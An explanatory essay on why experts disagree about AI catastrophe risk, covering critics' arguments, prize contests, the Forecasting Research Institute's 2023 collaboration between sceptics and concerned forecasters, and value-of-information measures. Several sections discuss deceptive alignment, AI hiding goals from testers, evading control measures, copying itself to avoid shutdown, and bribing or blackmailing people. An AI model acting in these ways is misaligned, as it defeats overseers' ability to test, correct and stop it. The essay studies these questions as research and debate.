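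A record of dated predictions also helps, particularly if the critic admits the misses. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, published a forecast in 2021 of what AI would look like by 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call its technical predictions eerily accurate. Kokotajlo conceded in a discussion with one of them that its predictions about social effects were mostly wrong.

The last check is whether the critic's income depends on the answer. AI safety researchers might lose their jobs if the danger turned out to be negligible. Yann LeCun, who puts the risk near zero, runs a company that is developing an alternative to language models, so he gains if people think language models are a dead end. These interests don't make anyone's arguments wrong, but few people who know the subject well are free of them, so it is safest to rely on arguments that readers can check for themselves.

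### Interviews, prizes and reviews

AI Impacts looked for optimists. Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, instead interviewed 97 AI researchers in early 2022, nearly all chosen because they had submitted papers to one of two leading conferences. Two funders then offered prizes. The Future Fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, announced one in 2022 (Beckstead, *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*). Open Philanthropy ran a smaller contest the next year, and *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) gives the results.

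| Project | Size | Did it draw outsiders? | Did the sponsor's view change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts interviews, 2019 | 5 researchers | Two of the five | No new estimate published |
| Gates's interviews, 2022 | 97 researchers | Yes, nearly all | Not measured |
| Future Fund prize, 2022 | Prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million | Unknown | FTX collapsed before the deadline |
| Open Philanthropy contest, 2023 | 135 entries, $225,000 in prizes | Some | Not much |
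| Reviews of Carlsmith's argument | 12 reviewers, then a group of superforecasters | Partly | Carlsmith moved slightly |
| Field's survey, 2025 | 111 experts | Yes, mostly | Not measured |

None of these projects clearly drew outsiders and also changed its sponsor's view.

Three of the optimists that AI Impacts interviewed, Shah, Adam Gleave and Paul Christiano, took the danger seriously and already worked on AI safety. All three expected AI to develop gradually enough for people to fix problems as they appeared. Shah gave a 90% chance that AI systems would be safe without additional intervention. Christiano has since become more worried.

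The economist Robin Hanson, an outsider among the five, said that informed critics already exist and that nobody answers them. Hanson had debated Yudkowsky early on and kept publishing criticisms, but got little response once Yudkowsky's side had found funding. He said that people worried about AI rush to answer a careless remark by someone famous but ignore the longest-standing and most thoughtful critics. Bergal found that the interviewees generally wanted more engagement, especially with the pessimists at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose reasons several of them did not understand.

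Gates's invitations offered payment and did not mention AI safety, so they reached people who had not chosen the subject. But Gates recalls that the response rate was usually below 5% and thinks it favoured friendly, sociable people. Of the 95 who gave a view, 55 at some point called it a valid argument that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Thirty of those 55 had never heard of AI alignment. Researchers who had heard of it were only slightly more likely to accept the argument, which is further evidence against Field's explanation. The doubters often said that ordinary development would solve the problem, that testing would catch faults, or that humans have similar problems with one another.

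A researcher who hears an argument for the first time can give only a first reaction, and the interviewer can influence the answers. *Quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers* reports that 51% of the participants in a follow-up five to six months later said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs. The interviews may therefore have changed the researchers' views more than the interviewer's.

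The Future Fund hoped that large prizes would persuade outsiders to study the risk. It published its own probabilities for them to challenge, including a 15% chance that humanity would lose control of AGI with catastrophic results if someone built AGI by 2070. It offered $500,000 for an analysis that moved this figure to 7% or 35%, and more for larger changes. By Bayes' rule, lowering the figure from 15% to 7% requires evidence about 2.3 times as likely if AGI would not cause such a catastrophe as if it would. A panel of superforecasters would check for deserving entries that the fund had passed over, since people might doubt that the fund would admit it had wasted tens of millions of dollars.

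One commenter thought the fund had published its numbers but not enough of its reasons, and feared that entrants would attack arguments it didn't hold and that it would take their failure as confirmation. Others noted that nobody could win by showing that AI matters but the fund was working on the wrong part of the problem. After FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, Beckstead, who had left the fund, wrote that it would probably never pay the prizes.

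Open Philanthropy (2023) hoped its own contest would save some of the unfinished entries. Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow won one of the two first prizes for arguing that if investors expected AI to make everyone rich or kill everyone within 30 years, they would save less, so interest rates would be higher than they were. David Wheaton won a second prize for arguing that deceptive alignment, in which an AI behaves well until it has enough power to stop, is less than 1% likely by default. Jason Schukraft, who announced the results, later warned against concluding that the winning entries had changed the judges' views very much. The judges had also rewarded clear arguments for conclusions they rejected.

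Schukraft called the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament the best recent challenge to Open Philanthropy's views, though it wasn't an entry. The tournament had used none of Open Philanthropy's money, and it received a separate award of $75,000. By the time of the award, Open Philanthropy had also recommended $6.3 million in grants for the institute's later research. Supporting good critics makes sense, but it also makes them financially dependent on the people they criticise.

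### Doubts about current methods

LeCun has long argued that language models cannot reach human-level intelligence, because they produce text one small piece at a time and lack a working model of the physical world. Part of the argument is mathematical. If each piece has an independent chance e of taking an answer off course, and the system can never recover, an answer of n pieces stays on course with probability

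(1 − e)ⁿ

If each piece of an AI system's output has an independent 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chance that the output contains no errors is 37% for 1,000 pieces and 0.7% for 5,000. The math is correct, but a system that checks its work can fix its mistakes, and AI systems now usually succeed at tasks that take a person hours.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell warns that a machine's high test score may not mean what a person's would, because machines can find shortcuts. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue that GPT-4's reported score in the top 10% on the bar exam is weak evidence of whether it could practise law. This is still a good reason not to read too much into exam results, but it is a weaker objection to results that no test-setter knew in advance.

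In Field's survey, only 27% agreed that existing methods could produce AI that does better scientific research than the best human scientists. One respondent wrote that language models lacked the reasoning needed to produce new knowledge. Even Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement by the *AI 2027* team, Narayanan and Kapoor, was too cautious. It predicted that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. By September 2026, AI had solved a famous open problem in mathematics. It is debatable whether the AI did so independently and whether mathematics is a science, but the claim that these systems can't produce new knowledge is now wrong.

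LeCun could reply that today's systems add tools, search and further training to the text prediction he criticised. That may defend his claim about language models alone, but it makes the claim much less reassuring, because developers can add whatever works. Success in mathematics does not show how quickly machines can learn from experience in the physical world. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because developers could not safely let them learn by crashing. The AI Futures Project replies that some teenagers drive passably after 10 or 20 hours of practice, and sees no reason why machines should always need more.

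### Doubts about runaway self-improvement

Many forecasts of sudden danger assume that AI will improve itself, and that each improvement will speed up the next. The philosopher David Thorstad, who gave the lowest estimate in response to Carlsmith, has argued that this is unlikely. He says that good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, that some steps in research can't be hurried, and that a huge increase in computing power often brings only a modest gain in ability. He cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that doubling the density of computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

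Whether AI progress speeds up depends on whether the amount of research AI systems do grows faster than the amount needed to double their ability again. Suppose AI systems do all the research, each doubling of their ability doubles the research they do in a month, and the first doubling takes 12 months. If each further doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the one before, the next two take 9 and 6.75 months, and progress accelerates until something else limits it. If each needs three times as much, the next two take 18 and 27 months, and progress slows down.

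By this standard, the figure for chips is less reassuring than it sounds. Density doubled roughly 20 times over the period, so each doubling needed only about 15% more researchers than the last. A workforce that doubled each time would have been more than large enough. Thorstad's stronger point is that doubling an AI's computing power doesn't double its research ability. Bottlenecks could also limit progress, because if a fifth of research time goes to experiments that nobody can speed up, even infinitely fast thinking would make research only five times as fast.

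Narayanan and Kapoor think self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence, because better technical design can't remove the obstacles outside the laboratory. They also wrote that researchers were nowhere close to achieving self-improvement. That claim looks weaker since Anthropic and METR reported in 2026 that the pace of AI progress had roughly doubled. But a large one-off gain from automation could also produce a single doubling, so the reports do not refute Thorstad. In a passage that the joint statement quotes, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if self-improvement is achieved.

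### Slow adoption and human control

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to be as important as electricity and to spread about as slowly, because companies have to turn new methods into products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations and laws have to adapt. Electric power did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until factory owners redesigned their buildings and production lines around it. Safety concerns slow adoption further. For example, one hospital tool for detecting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. Its developer had let it use whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics as an input.

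The AI Futures Project replies that the boldest users, not the most careful institutions, determine how fast AI is adopted. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without their hospitals' involvement. It adds that the most important adopters are AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies can use a new model on the day they finish it, and Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis. A terrorist group would not have to wait for the economy to adapt either. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, another reply, treats biological attacks as the most concrete catastrophic risk. Narayanan and Kapoor would defend against such attacks by screening purchases of dangerous materials, which protects people only if governments do it.

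In a separate argument about safety, they accept that AI may keep getting more capable but think people can stop capable systems from becoming powerful. Developers can give a system access only to what it needs, monitor it, make its actions reversible and add automatic cut-offs. They also expect dangerous systems to fail early. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owner would shut it down long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

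That would catch a clumsy system but not one that behaves well whenever people test it. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception an engineering problem, and note that defenders can look for it by inspecting a system's internals and using other AI. The AI Futures Project agrees that such controls are valuable while AI is near human level, but compares using them against a much more capable system to using good passwords against a hostile intelligence service. Intelligence services also check whether their own staff are loyal, and the AI equivalent is alignment.

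The joint statement narrows this disagreement. Both sides agree that AI systems will continue to be misaligned, often in ways that tests don't detect, and that nobody should give them enough power to cause a catastrophe. This agreement weakens the argument that dangerous systems will fail early, so Narayanan and Kapoor have to rely mainly on limiting what AI can access. Those limits may well work, but companies and governments would have to keep them in place while competitors gained from relaxing theirs.

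The economic half of the argument has held up better in 2026, since AI has still not had large effects on GDP or employment. But Narayanan and Kapoor say that a person can accept their economic argument without accepting the one about safety. Their prediction about forecasting is more doubtful now that the best bots have almost caught up with Metaculus's professional forecasters. It still holds, but it will fail if the bots beat the professionals by a wide margin.

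### From goals to catastrophe

In 2022 Katja Grace, who leads the survey of AI researchers, published a list of counterarguments that do not depend on AI progress being slow. She divides the usual case for catastrophe into three claims and finds gaps in each: that advanced AI will pursue goals, that those goals will be bad for humans, and that an AI with bad goals will bring about a bad future.

People pursue goals loosely, dropping them when they get bored or would have to give up too much. An AI could be very useful while pursuing goals just as loosely, and the danger comes mainly from systems that pursue them relentlessly. An AI whose only goal is to finish today's task would also gain little from taking over the world. The best reply is that customers will pay for systems that persist through long projects and get around obstacles, and developers are succeeding in building them. This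 makes the first claim more plausible than it was in 2022, though a system can persist with a task without having any goal beyond it.

Grace also questions whether an AI's goals would have to be exactly right. Nobody can write down precisely what a human face looks like, yet image generators learned to draw convincing ones from examples. Perhaps AI can learn human values equally well. But trainers can check the faces directly, whereas they can only infer an AI's goals from its behaviour. An AI whose goal is to help people may behave exactly like one whose goal is to win their approval, until the second no longer needs that approval. Greater ability doesn't settle the question either way. It helps a system understand what people want, which answers the old worry about machines that take orders too literally, but the system could understand what people want without having the same goals.

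The hardest objection to dismiss concerns corporations. A large company can do things that no individual can, and its goals often conflict with other people's. If superhuman ability and imperfect goals were enough for catastrophe, companies should already have caused one. Worried people reply that companies consist of humans, who work at human speed, need a habitable planet and can refuse orders or call the police. A workforce of AI systems might have none of these limits. This is a good reply, but it makes the case for worry depend on how large an advantage AI would have over people with AI tools of their own. Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagreed about much the same question.

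## What happens when the two sides examine their disagreement together?

When worried people and their critics argue in print, each side can choose which of the other's arguments to answer. A few projects have had them work on the same questions instead. The most thorough was the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, in which 22 people spent eight weeks trying to find out why they disagreed about AI. They learned a good deal about the reasons but hardly changed their estimates.

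### Designing a test with an opponent

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman wanted scientists to replace published criticisms, replies and rejoinders with what he called adversarial collaboration. The opponents design a study together, write down in advance what each of them predicts, and ask a neutral arbiter for help when they get stuck. Kahneman tried it with the psychologist Ralph Hertwig, who thought people would stop making the mistake in the Linda experiment if researchers reworded the question. They agreed on the experiments but still drew different conclusions from the results.

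Adversarial collaborations seem rarely to produce a clear winner. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, asked 29 scholars from 13 of these projects whether anyone had changed their beliefs. About 34% said yes, 24% said no and 41% said it was complicated. Nobody reported that their own theory alone had turned out to be wrong. One participant said of people's minds, "They just open them a little wider." Still, 27 of the 29 said they would do it again, and most thought the research was better than their other work. These answers probably make the method look better than it is, because nobody who had abandoned a project replied.

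The Center for Applied Rationality, a Californian non-profit, developed and teaches double crux, a simpler technique for two people in conversation. A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's credence on the main question. The two people look for a question that is a crux for both of them and that they answer differently.

Ana and Ben from the earlier example put the risk of catastrophe at 20% and 2%. Suppose both think the risk is 30% if AI systems learn to hide bad goals from their testers and 0.5% if they don't. Ana thinks there is a 65% chance that AI systems will learn to do this, and Ben thinks there is a 5% chance, which accounts for their disagreement. They can now study whether AI systems hide their goals instead of arguing about the overall risk. But if Ben thought the risk was 2% either way, no discovery about hiding would change his estimate, so the question would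 be a crux for Ana but not for him.

Nobody can run a decisive experiment on AI catastrophe, so the institute asked its participants to look for cruxes that would resolve by 2030. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which comes from an adversarial collaboration on theories of consciousness, warns that a similar search, for tests on which every theory makes a prediction, can lead researchers to peripheral tests.

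### Eight weeks in 2023

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the institute's full report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, in March 2024. Their journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, followed in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

The institute chose its 11 sceptics from the 2022 tournament. All had put the chance of extinction caused by AI below 1%, and most had explained their forecasts especially well. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. To find 11 concerned participants, the institute first asked staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, for recommendations. It then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. It wanted people who would probably put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10% and could explain why.

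During April and May, the participants argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other group. The pair summarised each other's views, then looked for cruxes. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls and stepped in when forum exchanges turned hostile. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes and made forecasts on the most promising ones. The median sceptic worked 80 hours and the median concerned participant worked 31.

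Here are their probabilities that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100:

| Group | | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | Median | 25% | 20% |
| | Mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| | Range | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptics | Median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| | Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| | Range | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |

The medians moved slightly closer, but little of the change came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six cited the response of governments and the public to AI, which was unusually strong that spring because GPT-4 had just come out. One of these three went from 60% to 30%. Another participant moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover that would fall short of it, and one gave no reason. Only one cited something they might have learned from the other side, a better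 understanding of how often other species died out after humans arrived.

Five of the sceptics raised their estimates, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error. Their median rose but their mean fell, so the group did not clearly move in either direction.

Participants' reactions to policy news also showed how poorly people predict what will change their minds. When the institute asked, concerned participants often expected particular AI policies to make little difference to their estimates. Several later lowered their estimates because politicians had started paying attention.

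### Had they understood each other?

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the gap. The first was that the two groups had never properly engaged with each other, as some readers of the tournament's results had suspected. This time the sceptics heard the case for concern. The institute gave them a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky and other material that Open Philanthropy's staff recommended. It also held three question sessions with experts on AI risk, including one from Google DeepMind.

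At the end, everyone listed the best arguments on both sides, and the lists mostly matched. The concerned participants knew that the sceptics thought too many things would have to go wrong by 2100, that killing everyone would be very hard, and that too few real examples supported the case for concern. One sceptic, called Blake in the report, wrote the other side's arguments in the voice of an exasperated worrier, complaining of the sceptics' "smug dismissiveness".

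The concerned group's own list of reasons began with the argument that humanity survives only if many things go right. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' version of that list left this argument out. The omission is significant because the argument reverses the one sceptics favour. A participant called Teshi explained that sceptics multiply the probabilities of the steps to extinction, while concerned people multiply the probabilities of the steps to survival. Soares had made the same point to Carlsmith. The sceptics could therefore repeat most of the other side's reasons and still miss how its members combined them.

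The report calls its evidence against this first explanation "moderate" in the summary and "strong" in the conclusion. "Moderate" is fairer, because the institute did not ask participants whether the other group had understood their arguments, and some volunteered that it hadn't.

The teaching also went mostly one way, since only the sceptics got a reading list from the other side. The project is therefore good evidence that 80 hours of work, much of it spent on the case for concern, would not convert these sceptics. It is much weaker evidence of how an equally thorough course in scepticism would affect the concerned group.

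### Do they expect different things by 2030?

If the groups disagreed only about the next few years, they would agree on the risk of catastrophe once they assumed the same events in those years. Conditional forecasts let the institute test this. One question asked whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median sceptic 1%. When participants assumed that it would happen, the groups still differed on existential catastrophe, with median probabilities that were also 25% and 1%.

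Rosenberg and colleagues estimate that any single question about the period to 2030 accounts for only about 5% to 10% of the disagreement. This is partly because a person's current estimate has to equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% therefore can't expect more than a 10% chance of seeing evidence that raises it to 1%, so sceptics will nearly always expect to remain sceptics. Several surprises together might move them further, but the institute did not ask about combinations.

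### Different timetables

The third explanation, that the groups expect different things in the long run, has better support. Both groups do expect very capable AI, though. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at mental work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. So the sceptics' 0.12% estimate can't come mainly from doubts that such AI will exist this century.

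At a participant's suggestion, the institute also asked about a wider set of harms over 1,000 years. The set included human extinction caused by AI, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 out of 10. The median probabilities that at least one of these would happen were:

| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
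| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Any time in the next 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

(Each figure is the median of a separate set of answers, so the periods need not add up to the total.)

The agreement in the last row is weaker than it looks, because the two groups had different harms in mind. For the period before 2100, the median concerned participant put the chance that AI would intentionally cause human extinction at 12%, while the median sceptic put it at 0.02%. The sceptics' median was higher for a collapse in well-being caused by people misusing AI, at 4% against 2%. There is also no evidence that anyone can forecast 1,000 years ahead. The table does show that these sceptics don't think AI is safe, and that they expect most of the danger to come after everyone now alive has died.

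The groups differed even more about when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Three of the 11 sceptics said it would never happen.

The sceptics thought that AI that beats people at nearly all mental work would need another 350 years to displace them. They argued that the few tasks left over may be the important ones, as developers of self-driving cars discovered, and that robots will lag behind software. They also gave a 20.4% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely, compared with the concerned group's 4%. The concerned group replied that an AI without a body could bribe or blackmail people into acting for it, and that AI would soon speed up its own development.

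The disagreement over the long delay deserves more attention than it gets, because a sceptic who stopped believing in the delay would have to assign to this century much of the risk they now place in later ones.

The groups also disagreed about what an advanced AI would want. Blake asked who in their right mind would try to eradicate cockroaches from every inch of the Earth. Concerned participants answered that an AI could kill people without hunting them down, either as a side effect of enormous building projects or to protect its control of resources. The difficulty of killing the last survivors explains only some of the gap. When the institute asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the concerned group's median was still 32% and the other group's was 1%.

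### Different ideas of good evidence

The last explanation is that the groups reason differently about the future in general. Both accept that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagree about which claim is extraordinary. The sceptics think it is the claim that AI will wipe out a species that has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group thinks it is the claim that humans will go on living alongside something much more intelligent. The sceptics also distrust theoretical arguments with many steps, which the concerned group is more willing to rely on.

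The two sides also trusted different people. If at least three of five named alignment researchers said by 2030 that they had halved their estimates, the median concerned participant's probability of catastrophe would fall to 6%, while the median sceptic's would not change. Gus, a sceptic, explained that these researchers seemed to think very differently from him, so if they couldn't convince him now, he saw little reason to follow them later.

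One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary objected that trusting long arguments is a worldview only if the concerned group also trusts them on other subjects. If its members trust such arguments only about AI, they may be making an exception for an idea they are attached to. The project covered only AI, so it can't settle this.

Another reader suggested that people who predict a break with the past always need longer arguments, because their opponents can point to the historical record. Someone replied that this was true, but that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade people with excellent forecasting records is a very bad sign. That reply is weaker now than it was in 2024 because superforecasters have badly underestimated AI progress, but their record of predicting actual harm gives less reason to dismiss them.

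This explanation is the least tested of the four. Rosenberg and colleagues arrived at it by reading what participants wrote, and they don't know whether such differences come from training, personality, social incentives or something else.

### Who was missing from the room

With 11 people in a group, the median is the sixth-highest answer, so one or two people can move it. The drop from 25% to 20% would therefore mean little even if every participant had credited the debate for it.

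The selection of participants matters more. The sceptics had already spent four months in a tournament that rewarded persuasive arguments, and the institute picked them because their estimates had stayed below 1%. Most of the concerned participants worked on AI safety or knew the field well. People whose views have survived so much argument are unlikely to change their minds, so their failure to do so is weak evidence about people who are still undecided.

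Open Philanthropy paid for the project, suggested or approved the concerned experts and recommended the sceptics' reading, so the sceptics mainly heard the version of the case for concern that one funder found convincing. The funder's researchers would also have judged whether AI had caused a catastrophe. None of this shows that anyone distorted the results. Nine of the 11 sceptics were generalists. Technical critics such as LeCun and Narayanan might have raised different objections and been harder for the concerned group to answer.

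The difference in hours is less of a problem than it seems. If time alone brought people together, the sceptics should have moved further, because they spent more hours on the exercise, but they barely moved. Their longer hours also suggest that they took the exercise seriously.

### One hour with newcomers

The Harvard event described in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* had a very different audience. In March 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models may understand human values because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

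Of about 180 people there, 89 answered the same questions before and after. They estimated the chance that AI causes human extinction or similar disempowerment if companies carry on largely unimpeded. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change, because people had to choose from seven ranges and the median moved up by only one range. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most of them (54 of 89) gave the same answer both times.

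| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The pattern fits the 2023 project, where people who knew the arguments well hardly moved. The drop among experts comes from only two people, so it may be chance. The event also can't show that the newcomers' new estimates were any better. Soares was the main speaker and a co-author of the paper, no opponent gave a talk of equal length, and nobody asked the newcomers again a month later. People who have just heard a speaker warn of extinction may feel some pressure to agree, even in an anonymous poll, and a good sceptical speaker might have moved the same newcomers the other way.

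The audience also became more confident in its answers, which the paper treats as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs. The increase is weak evidence of that, because a persuasive talk can make people more confident whether or not its arguments are sound.

### Mapping an argument without the people

Bringing opponents together is slow and expensive. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to compare people who may never have met. The models broke each guest's argument in interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast into five kinds of premise: current facts, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, definitions and values. They also filled in unstated premises, which 76% of the conclusions needed.

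On existential risk, they found 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. When they paired these across speakers, the two conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of pairs, compared with 37% for AI's effect on jobs and 26% for its effect on human relationships. The opposing guests differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about causes.

LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do today. LeCun expects people to have AI assistants that block manipulative AI much as a spam filter blocks junk mail, and he expects countermeasures to follow each new danger. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He argues that the most complex software ever written would have to run without a single bug for a century or more, with no second chance after a failure. So they disagree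 largely about whether people can recover from mistakes, which is much more specific than the difference between LeCun's estimate of near zero and Yampolskiy's of 99.99%.

Koçak and colleagues argue that their method shows bystanders much of what the 2023 project took months to learn about the disagreement. Both the method and the project suggest that the dispute is not mainly about values. The method is an easy way to prepare for a conversation between opponents, but it can't replace one, because a transcript can't show what a person would concede when pressed by an opponent. A disagreement about how far to trust long theoretical arguments also doesn't fit neatly into any of the five kinds of premise.

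### Agreement on what to do

In November 2025, members of the AI Futures Project and of Narayanan and Kapoor's team used a joint statement in Asterisk to set out what they agreed on. They had already debated each other three times and were no longer trying to change each other's minds. The AI Futures Project had called its main disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor "paradigmatic", because it expects self-improving AI to make their arguments about what AI can't do irrelevant within two to ten years.

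The statement contains shared policies but no shared probability of catastrophe. Kapoor (2025) and his co-authors want governments to keep AI from controlling critical systems on its own, require openness and independent audits from developers, and prevent AI from improving itself without supervision. The list leaves out policies they disagree about, and its broad wording makes agreement easier. It is still more useful to a legislator than two incompatible forecasts, because the legislator can act before either team wins the argument.

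Some participants in the 2023 project held a roughly similar view. One sceptic wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying calls for the same policies as a 25% chance. Those figures are close to the two groups' median estimates for that event.

### What an outsider can do with two numbers

An outsider can learn from a disagreement even if its participants failed to resolve it. Suppose the outsider thinks that one group has roughly the right view of AI but can't tell which. If the outsider gives each group an equal chance of being right, the resulting estimate is about 10%, halfway between the concerned group's 20% and the sceptics' 0.12%. If the concerned group gets only one chance in ten, the estimate is still 2.1%, nearly 18 times the sceptics' median.

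The same calculation is awkward for the sceptics, many of whom stressed how uncertain such forecasts are. Someone whose final estimate is 0.12%, after taking everyone's views into account, can give at most a 0.6% chance that 20% is the right figure. They must be very confident that the concerned group is wrong, even after spending eight weeks with them. The concerned group's estimate allows for more doubt about their own view, since someone who began at 25% and gave the sceptics a one in five chance of being right would end at about 20%.

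Sceptics can reply that they may have been reporting their own impression, before allowing for other people's views. They can also reply that history is full of sincere groups who expected the end of the world, and that anyone who gave each of them a few per cent chance of being right would live in permanent alarm. The second reply is reasonable if the concerned group's arguments are no better than those of earlier prophets. That is partly a question of evidence, and the project's dated forecasts will help to answer it. On some of them, the groups differ in the opposite direction from what one might expect. In 2023, the median sceptic gave AI a 20% chance of solving one of several famous open problems in mathematics by 2030, while the median concerned participant gave it 10%.

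## Which observations in the next few years would change minds most?

The mathematics question divided forecasters, but its answer should change almost nobody's estimate of catastrophe. The question was whether AI would be responsible by 2030 for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of David Hilbert's open problems or a Millennium Prize problem. The answer now appears to be yes. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis is both a Hilbert problem and a Millennium Prize problem. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked forecasters in 2023 what such a result would mean, the median sceptic's probability of catastrophe was 0.12% with a solution and 0.10% without one. For the median concerned participant, the figures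 were 20% and 24%.

### Measuring what an answer is worth

The Forecasting Research Institute uses a measure called the value of information. It is the amount by which a person expects the answer to one question to improve their logarithmic score on another. Let U be the catastrophe and C the event that might change someone's mind. Then:

value of information = P(C) × D(P(U if C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U if not C), P(U))

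D(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

D is the expected gain from stating the new credence, p, instead of the old one, q, if p is right. It is zero when the answer leaves the credence unchanged.

Suppose Mia puts the probability of catastrophe at 10%. She thinks a certain warning sign has a 20% chance of appearing, and that she would raise her estimate to 25% if it did. If the sign didn't appear, her estimate would have to fall to 6.25%, so that the weighted average of the two stays at 10%. The sign's appearance would be worth 0.092 nats and its absence 0.009, so the value of information is 0.2 × 0.092 + 0.8 × 0.009, or about 0.026 nats.

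Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would reduce Mia's expected penalty from 0.325 nats to zero. Learning whether the warning sign appears would reduce it by 0.026 nats, about 7.9% as much. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) calls this the percentage of the maximum. It allows a fair comparison between people who start from very different probabilities.

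The score depends heavily on the choice of measure. The sign would move Mia by 6 percentage points on average and the oracle would move her by 18, so the sign would score 33% if we simply compared those changes. Rosenberg and colleagues prefer the logarithmic measure because a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. Their low percentages don't mean that people expect to learn nothing.

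### Measuring whether an answer brings people together

An answer can be valuable to two people and still leave them as far apart as before. The institute therefore also calculates the value of discrimination, which is how much an answer is expected to narrow the gap between them. It starts by asking how much each person would gain by switching to the other's probability if the other were right, and adds the two gains. For probabilities a and b, the sum simplifies to:

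disagreement = (a − b) × ln(odds of a ÷ odds of b)

value of discrimination = disagreement now − expected disagreement once the answer is known

The two people usually also disagree about how likely C is, so the expected disagreement uses the geometric mean of their odds. A positive result means they should end up closer together, and a negative result means they should end up further apart.

Ana and Ben, who put the risk at 20% and 2%, agreed that it would be 30% if AI systems learn to hide bad goals and 0.5% if they don't. Learning the answer would end their disagreement, so the question scores 100%. If Ben instead stayed at 2% whatever happened, the question would still score about 51%, because Ana would probably come down to roughly his level. She would do so if no hiding appears, and the geometric mean of their odds puts the chance of hiding at only 24%.

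### What the 22 participants expected to learn

The participants in the 2023 project gave ten-minute forecasts on 33 questions and spent about an hour on each of four. They estimated how likely each event was and what they would think if it happened, and the institute calculated what they should think if it did not. The table has some of the results for questions that resolve by 2030, with the concerned group's median first:

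| Event | Probability (concerned / sceptics) | Share of the maximum value (concerned / sceptics) |
|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% / 1% | 1.35% / 0.90% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% / 3% | 2.43% / 0% |
| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | 11.5% / 2% | 2.04% / 0% |
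| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% / 5% | 1.51% / 0.01% |
| The median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament gives AI catastrophe at least 5% | 30% / 5% | 0.43% / 1.15% |
| Top superforecasters are at least 90% sure that technology able to wipe out humanity will exist by 2100 | 40% / 20% | 0% / 0.45% |
| A developer tries to disable an expensive AI after it seeks power | 30% / 5% | 0.38% / 0.04% |
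| The US economy grows by at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030 | 25% / 10% | 0% / 0% |
| The US government requires tests before AI systems are deployed | 80% / 10% | 0% / 0% |

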